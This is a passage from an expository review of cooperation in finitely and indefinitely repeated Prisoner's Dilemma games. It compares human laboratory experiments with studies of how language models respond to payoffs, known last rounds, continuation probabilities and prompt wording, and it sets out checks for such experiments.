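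James Andreoni and John Miller tested the reputation argument on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that the model seemed to predict behaviour well. Early cooperation in a game with a known end is therefore weak evidence of kindness, because a selfish player with slight doubts about the partner would also cooperate early.

### How cooperation unravels

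In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), the largest study of games with a known last round, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four and eight rounds. Both the payoffs and the number of rounds affected how many people cooperated at the start. Neither would matter if people followed backward induction, because nobody would ever cooperate. Much of the difference tracked an index of the same kind as p*.

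With practice, players settled on threshold strategies. They cooperated as long as their partner did, up to a certain round, and defected from then on. As they gained experience, the first defection came earlier.

If everyone cooperates through round 9 and defects in round 10, each player earns 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 points. A player who defects from round 9 while their partner waits until round 10 earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. Once everyone defects from round 9, each earns only 26, and a player can gain 2 points by defecting from round 8. Players can therefore learn to defect earlier, one round at a time, without reasoning all the way back from the last round to the first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found that this learning can be very slow, so a good deal of cooperation may survive even among people who have played many games.

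Some people also cooperate in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which draws on Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel among others, puts the usual rate at 10% to 20%.

The average cooperation rate over all rounds depends on both the share of pairs that start to cooperate and the round in which they stop. With practice, more pairs can start to cooperate but stop in an earlier round. Two studies with the same average may therefore have recorded quite different behaviour, and so may two studies that ran different numbers of supergames.

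### Two players who act alike

Ann and Dora illustrate why the reason for cooperating matters. Both play the open-ended game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75. Ann cares only about her own points. She thinks her partner is equally likely to play Grim or always defect. The probability she gives Grim, 0.5, is above this game's p* of 0.2, so she cooperates in round 1.

Dora values each point her partner gets at 0.7 of a point of her own. In a single round, the outcomes are worth this much to her:

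| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Dora cooperates | 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 | 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Dora defects | 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 5 | 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7 |

Cooperating is better for Dora whatever her partner does, so she cooperates in round 1 as well. An observer who sees only that round cannot tell her and Ann apart. If they then play a one-shot game with the same payoffs, Ann defects and Dora cooperates. A prediction based on their identical first choices would be wrong for one of them.

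Knowing Dora's motive doesn't settle what she will do in every game either. Her 0.7 is only just enough here, since she needs at least two thirds to resist exploiting a cooperator. With the "mild" and "harsh" payoffs described at the start, the same concern for her partner leads to different choices in a single round:

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
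| Standard (5, 3, 1, 0) | Cooperates (5.1 against 5) | Cooperates (3.5 against 1.7) |
| Mild (4, 3, 2, 0) | Cooperates (5.1 against 4) | Defects (2.8 against 3.4) |
| Harsh (7, 3, 1, 0) | Defects (5.1 against 7) | Cooperates (4.9 against 1.7) |

Dora has the same concern for her partner in all three games, but she looks like an unconditional cooperator in the standard game and like a reciprocator in the mild one. In the harsh game she does the opposite of what her partner does.

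A known last round may not separate Ann from Dora as well as a one-shot game does. Emil, for example, is willing to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with him, even in the last round. But if he expects his partner to defect in that round, he defects too, and his choice looks exactly like Ann's. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to remove Emil's uncertainty about what his partner will do.

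### Asking about the last round in advance

Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens designed an experiment that does this. In 2007 they recruited 180 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and each person played one repeated game with one partner. The payoffs were T = 33, R = 22, P = 15 and S = 10, and another round followed with probability δ = 0.6. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium among selfish players only if δ is at least 0.61. They chose a value just below this so that, as in a game with a fixed number of rounds, selfish players would have reason to cooperate only if they thought some partners might reciprocate out of principle.

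In the main treatment, players chose before knowing whether the current round was the last, and gave a separate answer for each case. The first mover in each pair gave two answers, one in case the game continued after this round and one in case it ended. The second mover gave four, because the second mover's answers could also depend on what the first mover chose. The computer then revealed which case applied and carried out the matching choices. Players learned what their partner had done, but not what the partner would have done in the other cases.

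Four patterns of answers are of particular interest. The table gives the share of second movers' answers that followed each one.

| Second mover's pattern | If the game continues | If this is the last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defects | Defects | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copies the first mover | Defects | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copies the first mover | Copies the first mover | 6% |
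| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates | 5% |
| Other patterns | | | 13% |

Most cooperation was therefore strategic. Reputation builders made 57% of all cooperative choices by second movers, unconditional cooperators made 17% and strong reciprocators made 14%.

The second movers' answers reveal their motives because these players don't have to guess what the first mover will do. A second mover who defects in the last round even if the first mover cooperates cannot be defecting for fear of exploitation. If the same person returns cooperation whenever the game continues, the prospect of later rounds must explain the difference. Someone who returns cooperation in the last round must have another reason, because doing so gives up 11 points and there are no later rounds.

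A first mover's choice, by contrast, depends on what that player expects. Even a selfish first mover who believes that second movers always answer defection with defection will cooperate in the last round if the chance of a cooperative answer to cooperation seems to be at least 5 in 12, because defecting brings 15 points and cooperating brings either 22 or 10. A first mover who would like to cooperate will defect if that chance seems too small. In the experiment, second movers returned cooperation in only 21% of their last-round answers. At the observed rates, cooperating in that round earned a first mover about 12.5 points on average and defecting about 16. Unsurprisingly, the most common pattern among first movers, at 42%, was to cooperate if the game continued and defect if it ended, which fits both Ann and Emil.

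The researchers used the same data to explain why cooperation collapses at the end. It fell from 48% in rounds with more play to come to 15% in last rounds. When they matched the answers of the actual pairs, the drop was 32.9 percentage points. They attribute 18.6 points to first movers who expected second movers to defect, 13.6 to second movers who had been cooperating for strategic reasons, and less than one point to second movers who were reacting to more defection by first movers. First movers were therefore largely right to expect defection.

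Second movers who built a reputation earned about as many points as those who always defected (48.0 against 48.1), partly because first movers responded to reputation. If the game continued, first movers cooperated 79% of the time with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round and 28% of the time with one who had defected. Under simplifying assumptions, Reuben and Suetens calculate that a selfish second mover should build a reputation if just 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators. This figure resembles the small doubt in the theory of Kreps and colleagues, but it is so low because δ was just below the threshold. For δ = 0.5, the same formula gives 22%.

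Each of the three treatments had only 30 pairs, and only the main one collected all four answers, so the 6% of second movers who were strong reciprocators amounts to about two people. The finding that reputation building was far more common than strong reciprocity is more reliable than either percentage. In the other two treatments, players knew before each round whether it was the last, and in one of them second movers also saw the first mover's choice before choosing. Behaviour did not differ significantly between treatments, which suggests that asking for answers in advance did not change much, although a moderate effect could go undetected in groups this small. The participants were also beginners, and people often learn to cooperate strategically over several supergames, so practice might have increased the share of reputation builders.

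An earlier version of the study, from 2009, includes a second group at Northwestern University in the United States, bringing the total to 312 participants. Reuben and Suetens again found mostly strategic cooperation, but other motives mattered more when cooperation was more profitable. Dora's case shows how this can happen, since the same concern for a partner can be enough to produce cooperation under some payoffs but not others.

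### Does generosity predict cooperation?

Another way to look for motives is to measure generosity separately. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area, play about eleven repeated games each. Each person then played a dictator game, in which they could share $6 with a participant in a later session but could not hope for a favour in return.

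In the repeated game, a player could pay 2 units to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. Another round followed with probability δ = 7/8. The computer also reversed one choice in eight at random, and players did not know whether a partner's defection was deliberate. With the smallest benefit, 3 units, g and ℓ are both 2, so without errors mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium for any δ above two thirds. With the errors, constant defection was the only equilibrium. For the three larger benefits, equilibria with some cooperation still existed despite the errors.

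People who gave more in the dictator game cooperated more only in the treatment where cooperation was not an equilibrium. In the other three treatments, giving did not predict how often people cooperated, either overall or in first rounds, and selfish players were, if anything, slightly less likely to always defect.

This fits the comparison of Ann and Dora. When cooperation is in a player's own interest, selfish and generous people both have a reason to cooperate, so their choices reveal little about how generous they are. Generosity can make a difference when cooperation is not in the player's interest. Small changes in the set-up of a dictator game affect how much people give, which may make it a poor measure of generosity. It was not mere noise, though, since it picked up a relationship in one treatment. That treatment had only 72 participants, so the result deserves less confidence than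 the general pattern.

The participants' own explanations support this. In every treatment, a large majority rated their long-term earnings as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the partner, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting the partner. Dreber and colleagues also tested a model in which players, like Dora, put some weight on the partner's payoff. It could account for the cooperation in the least profitable treatment, but predicted too much in the most profitable ones.

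They also mention an experiment by Mariana Blanco and others that compared giving in a dictator game with behaviour in two games played only once. Giving predicted the choices of second movers in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who already knew what their partner had done, but not contributions to a shared project, where people chose without knowing what others would do. Here too, a motive was easier to detect when players did not have to guess others' choices.

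### Last rounds played by language models

Language models can be tested in the same kinds of games. The largest set of results on known last rounds comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Most of the games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the total number of rounds, the current round number and both players' earlier choices. It described the payoffs in words and labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, that changed from one trial to the next.

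Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against programmed opponents. A more advanced group of nine models faced only programmed opponents, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The programmed opponents included tit-for-tat, Grim, constant cooperation, constant defection and random play. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in ten-round games.

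| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

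Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate in round 9. In round 10, the last round, Claude Opus 4.6 continued as before, cooperating in 41 of 72 cases, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of 61. The samples are small, but this difference is much too large to be chance.

Affonso calls the first pattern "terminal-value cooperation", meaning that the model treats cooperation as good in itself, and the second "strategic exploitation". A third group, which includes GPT-5 Nano, hardly ever cooperates. A test that recorded only round 9 would not have shown the difference between the first two patterns.

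The 57% last-round rate combines ten cooperation games, four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The others include games about shared funds and resources, and one about whether to visit a bar that may be overcrowded. The bar game has no dominant choice, so backward induction does not predict zero cooperation there. The Prisoner's Dilemma versions probably still dominate the average, because they had 13 programmed opponents and most of the other games had far fewer.

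The rate also depends on how often those opponents cooperated. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after a defection. If it followed the same rule in round 10, a rate of 57% would mean that about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. With friendlier opponents, the rate could have been close to 100%. Affonso reports that in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's most advanced models cooperated in every round, and so in the last, with an opponent that always cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore behaves more like one of Reuben and Suetens's strong reciprocators, who were rare among the people in Tilburg, than like an unconditional cooperator.

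Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles reputation building, and Affonso links it to the theory of Kreps and colleagues. It is also the most profitable plan against tit-for-tat, earning 32 points over ten rounds, compared with 30 for constant cooperation and 14 for constant defection. But both players in these games choose at the same time, so the model, like a first mover, doesn't know its opponent's choice when it makes its own. It may defect in round 10 to exploit its opponent or because it expects the opponent to defect, and calling the pattern exploitation assumes the first motive.

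### A settled value or a missing step in the reasoning

Cooperation in a known last round cannot be strategic if the player understands the game. This leaves two main explanations for why Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates there. The model may value cooperating with a cooperative partner even when no rounds follow, or it may continue its earlier pattern without considering that the last round is different. Affonso prefers the first explanation but acknowledges that his design cannot rule out the second, in which the models aren't inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

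A player can defect in round 10 without backward induction, just by seeing that no round follows and that defection has the higher payoff, so "failing to reason backwards" doesn't quite describe the second explanation. Gemini 3 Pro saw this about round 10 but reasoned no further back, since its cooperation was the same in rounds 8 and 9. The two models therefore differ in how they treat the final round, not in how many rounds they reason back from it.

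Affonso cites the models' written reasoning as evidence of a settled value. Claude Opus 4.6 and similar models refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Gemini 3 models write about trust and reputation up to round 9, then about strategy and defection in round 10. This is some evidence that Gemini 3 models recognise the last round and act on it. It is weaker evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 has a settled value, because a model that repeated its earlier pattern out of habit could also keep writing about fairness.

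Smaller models show that last-round cooperation can occur without any such value. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models that researchers can run on their own computers. The smaller ones gave the same fixed response whether or not the game had a known end. A larger one responded to the type of game described in the prompt, but its behaviour did not change as the last round approached, whereas theory predicts defection and people's cooperation drops partially. The paper attributes this to a learned association between a type of game and a way of playing, without round-by-round reasoning.

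That finding may not apply to the models in Affonso's study, which are considerably more capable. GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models almost entirely stopped cooperating in round 10 after reading the same kind of prompt, so the prompt made the end clear enough for a model to act on. Claude Opus 4.6 very likely could work out that defection earns more in a final round, but it may not have done so before answering. Cooperating in round 10 against tit-for-tat also gives up only 2 points out of 32, so even a weak preference or a habit would be enough to produce it.

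The evidence thus favours a disposition to reciprocate over an inability to see the incentive, but it does not show that the disposition is a considered value. Reuben and Suetens's method could help to separate these possibilities. A researcher could tell the model that this is the last round, that nothing will follow, that its partner has already cooperated, and that defecting earns 5 points instead of 3, then ask for its choice. If the model had only overlooked the end, it should now defect. If it still cooperates, the researcher could raise T, the payoff for defecting, step by step. Dora would defect once T passed 5.1. The value of T at which a model starts to defect would show how much weight it gives to its partner's payoff.

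## Whether language models respond to the game they are given

The theory of repeated games predicts how behaviour changes with the payoffs or with δ, the chance of another round, but only for players who take notice of them. A person or language model that overlooked δ would play the same way at δ = 0.5 and at δ = 0.9. Language models' training data also contain a great deal of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model may repeat what people usually say about the game instead of working out an answer from the payoffs in the prompt. Its results should carry over to games with similar wording if it is relying on recall, but to games with similar payoffs if it is responding to incentives.

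*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that picking the equilibrium choice in a famous game does not show that a model can compute it, because the solutions have appeared thousands of times in training data. The study instead trained models on freshly generated payoff tables. When the options changed places, the trained models' choices followed the payoffs almost exactly, which a memorised answer would not do.

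Most other studies take models as their developers release them, change one feature of a game and see whether the choices change too.

### One round or several

Pal and colleagues made the widest range of such changes, testing Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3. They set the payoffs T, R, P and S to 5, 3, 1 and 0, except where the table gives other values in the same order. The table shows the number of trials, out of fifty, in which each model opened with L, the cooperative option.

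| Version of the game | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round only | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| "Several rounds" | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ends after each round with probability 0.01 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ends after each round with probability 0.5 | 50 | 10 or 23 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Several rounds, payoffs 19, 10, 9, 0 | 50 | 5 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
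| Several rounds, payoffs 20, 10, 10, 0 | 50 | 14 | 50 | 8 | 50 |
| Several rounds, "Maximize your own number of points" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated when the prompt ruled out any further interaction, and always did when it mentioned several rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cooperated more when the prompt mentioned several rounds. So whether these four models cooperate depends on more than the payoff matrix.

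Llama 3.3 cooperated in both versions. It may be generous, insensitive to repetition, or biased towards the letter L, which stood for cooperation in every prompt and always came first. A bias towards L cannot be the whole explanation, because the model chose R in some other situations.

Fifty trials are also less informative here than the number suggests, because the researchers chose settings that make a model's replies nearly the same each time. Identical answers therefore show that the model answers one prompt consistently, but it might give another answer to a slightly different prompt.

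### How likely another round is

Pal and colleagues then stated the chance w that the game would end after each round, and set it to 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. With these payoffs, cooperation is worth trying only if a player believes the chance of having a reciprocating partner is at least p*, which is about 0.5%, 6%, 14% and 100% for the four values of w. A player who wants only points has good reason to open with cooperation at the first three values and almost none at the last, so the step from 0.2 to 0.5 best tests whether a model responds to the game.

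Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not react to changes in w. GPT-5 became much less forgiving as w rose. After a round in which it had exploited its partner, it returned to cooperation in 39 of 50 trials at w = 0.2 and in 9 of 50 at w = 0.5, but it still opened with cooperation 49 times out of 50. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its opening move much. Its cooperative openings fell from 49 at w = 0.01 to 10 at w = 0.5 in the supplement's table of counts, or to 23 in its table of estimated strategies. The two tables disagree, but both show a clear fall. GPT-4o always opened with cooperation, and how readily it resumed cooperation after mutual defection varied with no clear pattern.

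Claude Sonnet 4 ignores w, which leaves it open to exploitation. It plays Forgiver, a strategy that defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner did not. Against a partner who always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the partner earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. In a game that never ends, this averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game may stop at any time, the defector benefits from getting the 5 first. At w = 0.5, a constant defector can expect 7.3 points against Forgiver, and a constant cooperator 6.

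Forgiver still did well. The researchers simulated 15 tournaments between the five models' strategies, each using the strategies from a different version of the game, and Claude Sonnet 4's came first in 12 of them. So high earnings against mostly cooperative opponents are poor evidence that a model has understood the rules.

Llama 3.3 played Grim, or very nearly, at every value of w. Two Grim players are in equilibrium at all four values (only just at 0.5), so the model could have made these choices whether it weighed the incentives or ignored them. A comparison with the original prompt suggests that it ignored them. When the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", Llama 3.3 cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after being exploited and in 28 after mutual defection. With a stated stopping probability of 1%, both figures dropped to zero, and they stayed at or near zero up to 50%. Since a 1% chance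 of stopping barely changes the incentives and a 50% chance changes them a great deal, the model apparently reacted to being given a stopping probability, regardless of its value.

Older models behaved similarly. Pal and colleagues cite work by Akata and others in which GPT-4 defected in every round when given a stopping probability, however small. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites an experiment in which two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates that hardly depended on δ or R.

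In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, only one model responded to the type of game, an instruction-trained model with about 32 billion parameters. Its cooperation was 1.8 to 3.3 game tokens higher when the prompt stated a chance of continuing than when it stated a fixed end. Models without instruction training did not respond at any size. But a model could respond to this difference and still treat a 90% chance of continuing the same as a 50% chance.

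Anwar and Georgalos tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, as a partner for people in a laboratory. It opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten supergames and rarely defected first. With their payoffs (37, 30, 17 and 0) and δ = 0.8, p* is 0.27, so cooperation was a reasonable choice for a player who wanted points. But δ stayed the same throughout, so the result does not show whether GPT-5.2 weighed the incentives or cooperated by default.

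A stated last round is a simpler test than a stated probability. Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other and themselves, with one game for each of the 15 pairings. When the prompt gave the length as "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When it gave the length as exactly ten, GPT-5 defected only in round 10, and did so in all its games, while the other four models never defected.

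Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o thus cooperated in the tenth round, although defecting brings the same advantage there as in the one-round game, where they never cooperated. They could clearly work out that advantage from a short prompt. As with the newer Claude models that Affonso tested, they may have been reciprocating nine rounds of cooperation, or they may not have connected "round 10" with the end of the game.

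### Changing what cooperation pays

In another series, Pal and colleagues raised the number of points a player gave up by cooperating, x, in steps from 0 to 10. Cooperating always gave the partner 10 points. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least x/10. The prompt mentioned only "several rounds", which doesn't determine δ, so nobody can say at which x below 10 a self-interested player should have stopped cooperating. At x = 10, such a player should defect, because mutual defection gives exactly as many points as mutual cooperation and a player can only lose by opening with cooperation.

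GPT-5's play reflected this. It opened with cooperation in 48 trials at x = 9 and 8 at x = 10. It also returned to cooperation after mutual defection less often as x rose, in 49 trials at x = 1 and 24 at x = 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cooperative openings fell from 46 to 5 over the same range. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 opened with cooperation in all fifty trials even at x = 10. However, at x = 10 Claude Sonnet 4 stopped returning to cooperation after mutual defection, which it had done every time at lower values of x.

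A game in which self-interest favours cooperation gives an even clearer test. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) used four games and described each player in the prompt as either cooperative or selfish. In one game, Harmony, a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does (5 points instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so selfish players should cooperate. When two selfish players could send each other a message in plain English before playing a single round, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 83%, Claude Haiku 4.5 57% and Mistral Large 4%.

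As a selfish player, Mistral Large defected in Harmony even though the prompt stated that cooperating was always better. It seems to have taken "selfish" to mean "uncooperative". It also defected as a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting does give the higher payoff, but this looks like the same habit, so it is poor evidence that the model compared the payoffs.

### The familiar story with the payoffs reversed

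In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Ong kept the words "cooperate" and "defect" but swapped their payoffs. In the flipped prompt, two prisoners who "defect" serve one year each and two who "cooperate" serve three, so "defect" is the cooperative move. A model that follows the payoffs should say "defect" in the flipped game about as often as it says "cooperate" in the standard one, so its "defect" rates in the two games should add up to roughly 100%.

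Ong tested GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, with and without a request to reason before answering, and ran each combination 20 times. The first version of the prompt identified the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma. The second dropped the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third presented the game as a competition, counted losses in dollars and named the options X and Y. The table gives the share of first-round answers that were "defect" (or Y), in the standard game and then in the flipped one.

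| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, direct answer | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Name removed | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Neutral wording | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the game was named, neither model reacted to the reversal. With neutral wording, the two rates add up to between 86% and 105%, about as close to 100% as one can expect from 20 runs. Both models could therefore use the payoffs, but did not when the wording suggested a familiar answer.

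The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. In the named version, both models proposed tit-for-tat because it usually works well in such games. In the second version, GPT-4o restated the two symmetrical outcomes correctly but described the other two as they are in the ordinary story, where the defector goes free. It also did worse when it reasoned first, answering "defect" 7 times out of 20 instead of 14. The difference is too small to be sure of, but reasoning may have given it more opportunity to recognise the game.

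The flipped prompt contradicts itself, and a reader who sees "Prisoner's Dilemma" above a table that punishes cooperation might reasonably suspect a typing error. Even if the models made the same guess, the problem for an experimenter remains, because they were still not playing by the stated payoffs. The neutral version also changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the labels alone contributed. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo date from 2024, and Ong did not test later reasoning models.

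### The same partner or a new one

Duffy and Ochs's experiment showed that people cooperate much less when their partner changes every round. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested whether five small open models do the same over 100 rounds. Their human figures come from an earlier experiment with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which the cooperation rate was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners.

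Most of the five models did not cooperate less when their partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%. Gemma 7B had the largest drop, from 93% to 88%.

It is unclear whether the models should have matched people, because the prompt described the model as a human with limited ability to calculate but also told it to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points over all rounds". Someone who followed that instruction would always defect against changing partners. The models neither matched people nor maximized their points. Qwen earned 300 points with changing partners, or 3 per round, so its opponent must have cooperated in every round, as Qwen did. The opponent had no memory and could not retaliate, so Qwen would have earned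 400 points by always defecting.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of stating that partners would change, because the second condition also removed the history of play from the prompt and used an opponent without memory. Any of the three could have affected the choices. Pal and colleagues' results show how much the history can matter. When their prompt described only the previous round, in which both players had cooperated, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated. When the prompt added that its partner had exploited it in the round before that, the model never cooperated.

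Gao and Raffo also report only one run of 100 rounds for each model and condition, and cooperation was always "blue", the first option listed. Qwen's perfect record may therefore reflect a preference for blue. Still, the study shows that researchers could not have used these models with this prompt to predict how people respond to a change of partners.

### One added sentence

Telling a model to maximise its points can change its behaviour even when the rules and payoffs stay the same. In one test, Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already defined the reward as the total over all rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o stopped cooperating on the first move altogether, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 still did so every time.

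Stopping was a poor way to maximise points. Over ten rounds against a partner who plays Grim, constant defection earns 14 points, while constant cooperation earns 30. The three models seem to have linked the sentence with selfishness, and selfishness with defection, much as Mistral Large did in Harmony.

Other added sentences gave the models a new goal. When told "Try to get more points than the other agent", every model except Llama 3.3 almost always defected. This makes sense, since a player who always defects can never finish behind. When told "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models defected almost constantly. Four friendlier sentences, such as "Think about fair outcomes", led every model to open by cooperating in all fifty trials. These results show that models follow instructions, but not whether they respond to payoffs.

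The effect of "Play like a pro" is harder to classify. The sentence barely changed the opening moves, but with it Claude Sonnet 4 returned to cooperation after exploiting its partner in only 5 trials, compared with 50 without it. A test that recorded only opening moves would not have detected this difference.

### Scoring a model against the wrong game

So far the question has been whether the model noticed the game. Sometimes the researchers' description of the game is at fault.

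Buscemi and colleagues compared cooperation in a single round with cooperation in the final round of a ten-round game whose length the models knew. For two selfish players exchanging messages in English, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 2% in the single round to 50% in the repeated game with Claude Haiku 4.5, and fell from 33% to 18% with DeepSeek-V3. Repetition therefore had no consistent effect across models. But the prompt stated that "only the penalty from the final round will be applied". In an ordinary repeated game, a player gives up points in early rounds in the hope of gaining more later. Here, cooperating in the first nine rounds did not affect a player's score, and defecting in the tenth offered the same advantage as in a single round. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having played nine rounds that did not count, and is not evidence for or against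 the theory of repeated games.

A mismatch of this kind led Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun to correct their own study in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. In February 2026 they tested seven models on five types of game, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with messages before each choice. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the number of the current round. The first release of the paper compared the results with the prediction for a game with a known end, which is constant defection. The models cooperated in about 94% of valid answers in the first two rounds and about 90% in the last five. These choices can be part of an equilibrium for players who do not know when a game will end, even though they appear to be a bad failure when compared with constant defection.

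The corrected version therefore reports the cooperation rate with no equilibrium to compare it to. The correction means that the experiment cannot show whether the models would have noticed a known end, but it does not show that they reasoned well.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that the models had not chosen many of the recorded moves. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the software recorded an empty reply as defection, which happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 1,920 moves. The first release had described that model as showing "strategic defection timing", a claim Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew.

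The empty replies also distorted the overall results, because about one recorded move in eight was a defection that no model had chosen. If the true cooperation rate is 89%, these defections alone would lower the recorded rate to about 78%, and the original data showed a decline to 76%. In an auction game, the software replaced unusable replies with the equilibrium bid, so a model that had not answered appeared to bid perfectly.

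A third error reversed a finding about wording. In a bluffing game, each player received a secret number from 1 to 6, claimed to have that number or a higher one, and could challenge the other's claim. The authors tried three descriptions of the game on two models. The first release reported no bluffing at all under the two reworded descriptions, because the analysis looked for information that those records lacked and counted its absence as zero. The corrected rates, for players with a secret number of 3 or less, are quite different:

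| Description of the game | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Payoffs only | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Rewording the game made GPT-4o-mini bluff about eight times as often but did not change how often Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed. Ten games per cell are enough to establish such a large change for these prompts, but its cause is unclear. Only the original wording used the word "bluff", and the other two showed the range of claims the player could make in each round, which may have encouraged higher claims. The result also comes from a single bluffing game, and either model might react differently to a reworded Prisoner's Dilemma.

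### Checking that a model has read the game

These failures suggest several checks, most of them easy to run. The simplest is to ask the model about the rules: how many points each player gets in each of the four outcomes, whether another round can follow, and whether earlier rounds count. The questions should cover all four outcomes, since GPT-4o got two right and two wrong in Ong's flipped game. Asking them in a separate conversation is safer, because working out the payoffs may change how the model plays. Correct answers rule out misreading, but the model may still choose out of habit.

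Reversing the payoffs tests whether the model uses them. With neutral labels, the researcher can also swap the letters, so that L stands for cooperation in half of the trials and for defection in the other half. A model guided by the payoffs will then change letters instead of repeating a favourite. Without such a swap, researchers cannot confidently interpret Llama 3.3's fifty choices of L or Qwen's hundred choices of blue. A model may still recognise the game when the labels are neutral. In Ong's neutral version, GPT-4o still referred to one option as cooperation. Unfamiliar payoffs make recall less useful, and a game like Harmony, where self-interest favours cooperation, would expose a model that merely links selfishness with defection.

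The prompt should also state how the game ends and which rounds count towards the score. To test whether a model responds to δ, researchers need values clearly on both sides of the point where the best choice changes. Three of Pal and colleagues' four values made cooperation attractive, and the fourth was exactly at that point. A value of δ = 0.25 would have been a better test. At that value, a constant cooperator playing against Grim earns 4 points on average and a constant defector earns 5.33, so no belief about the partner would make cooperation the more profitable plan.

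Finally, researchers need to keep the raw replies and report how many were empty, cut off or unreadable for each model and each version of the game. Gao and Raffo repeated the prompt until they got a valid letter and discarded the invalid replies. This is better than recording a default answer, but it can still bias the result. If a model runs out of space mainly when it reasons at length, the remaining answers come disproportionately from the times it reasoned least.

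## How payoffs are written down

Raising T gives players more reason to defect, so a player who responds to incentives may react to it. The same player should ignore a switch from dollars to cents, which makes every number a hundred times larger but leaves each outcome worth the same.

### Payoffs that change the incentives

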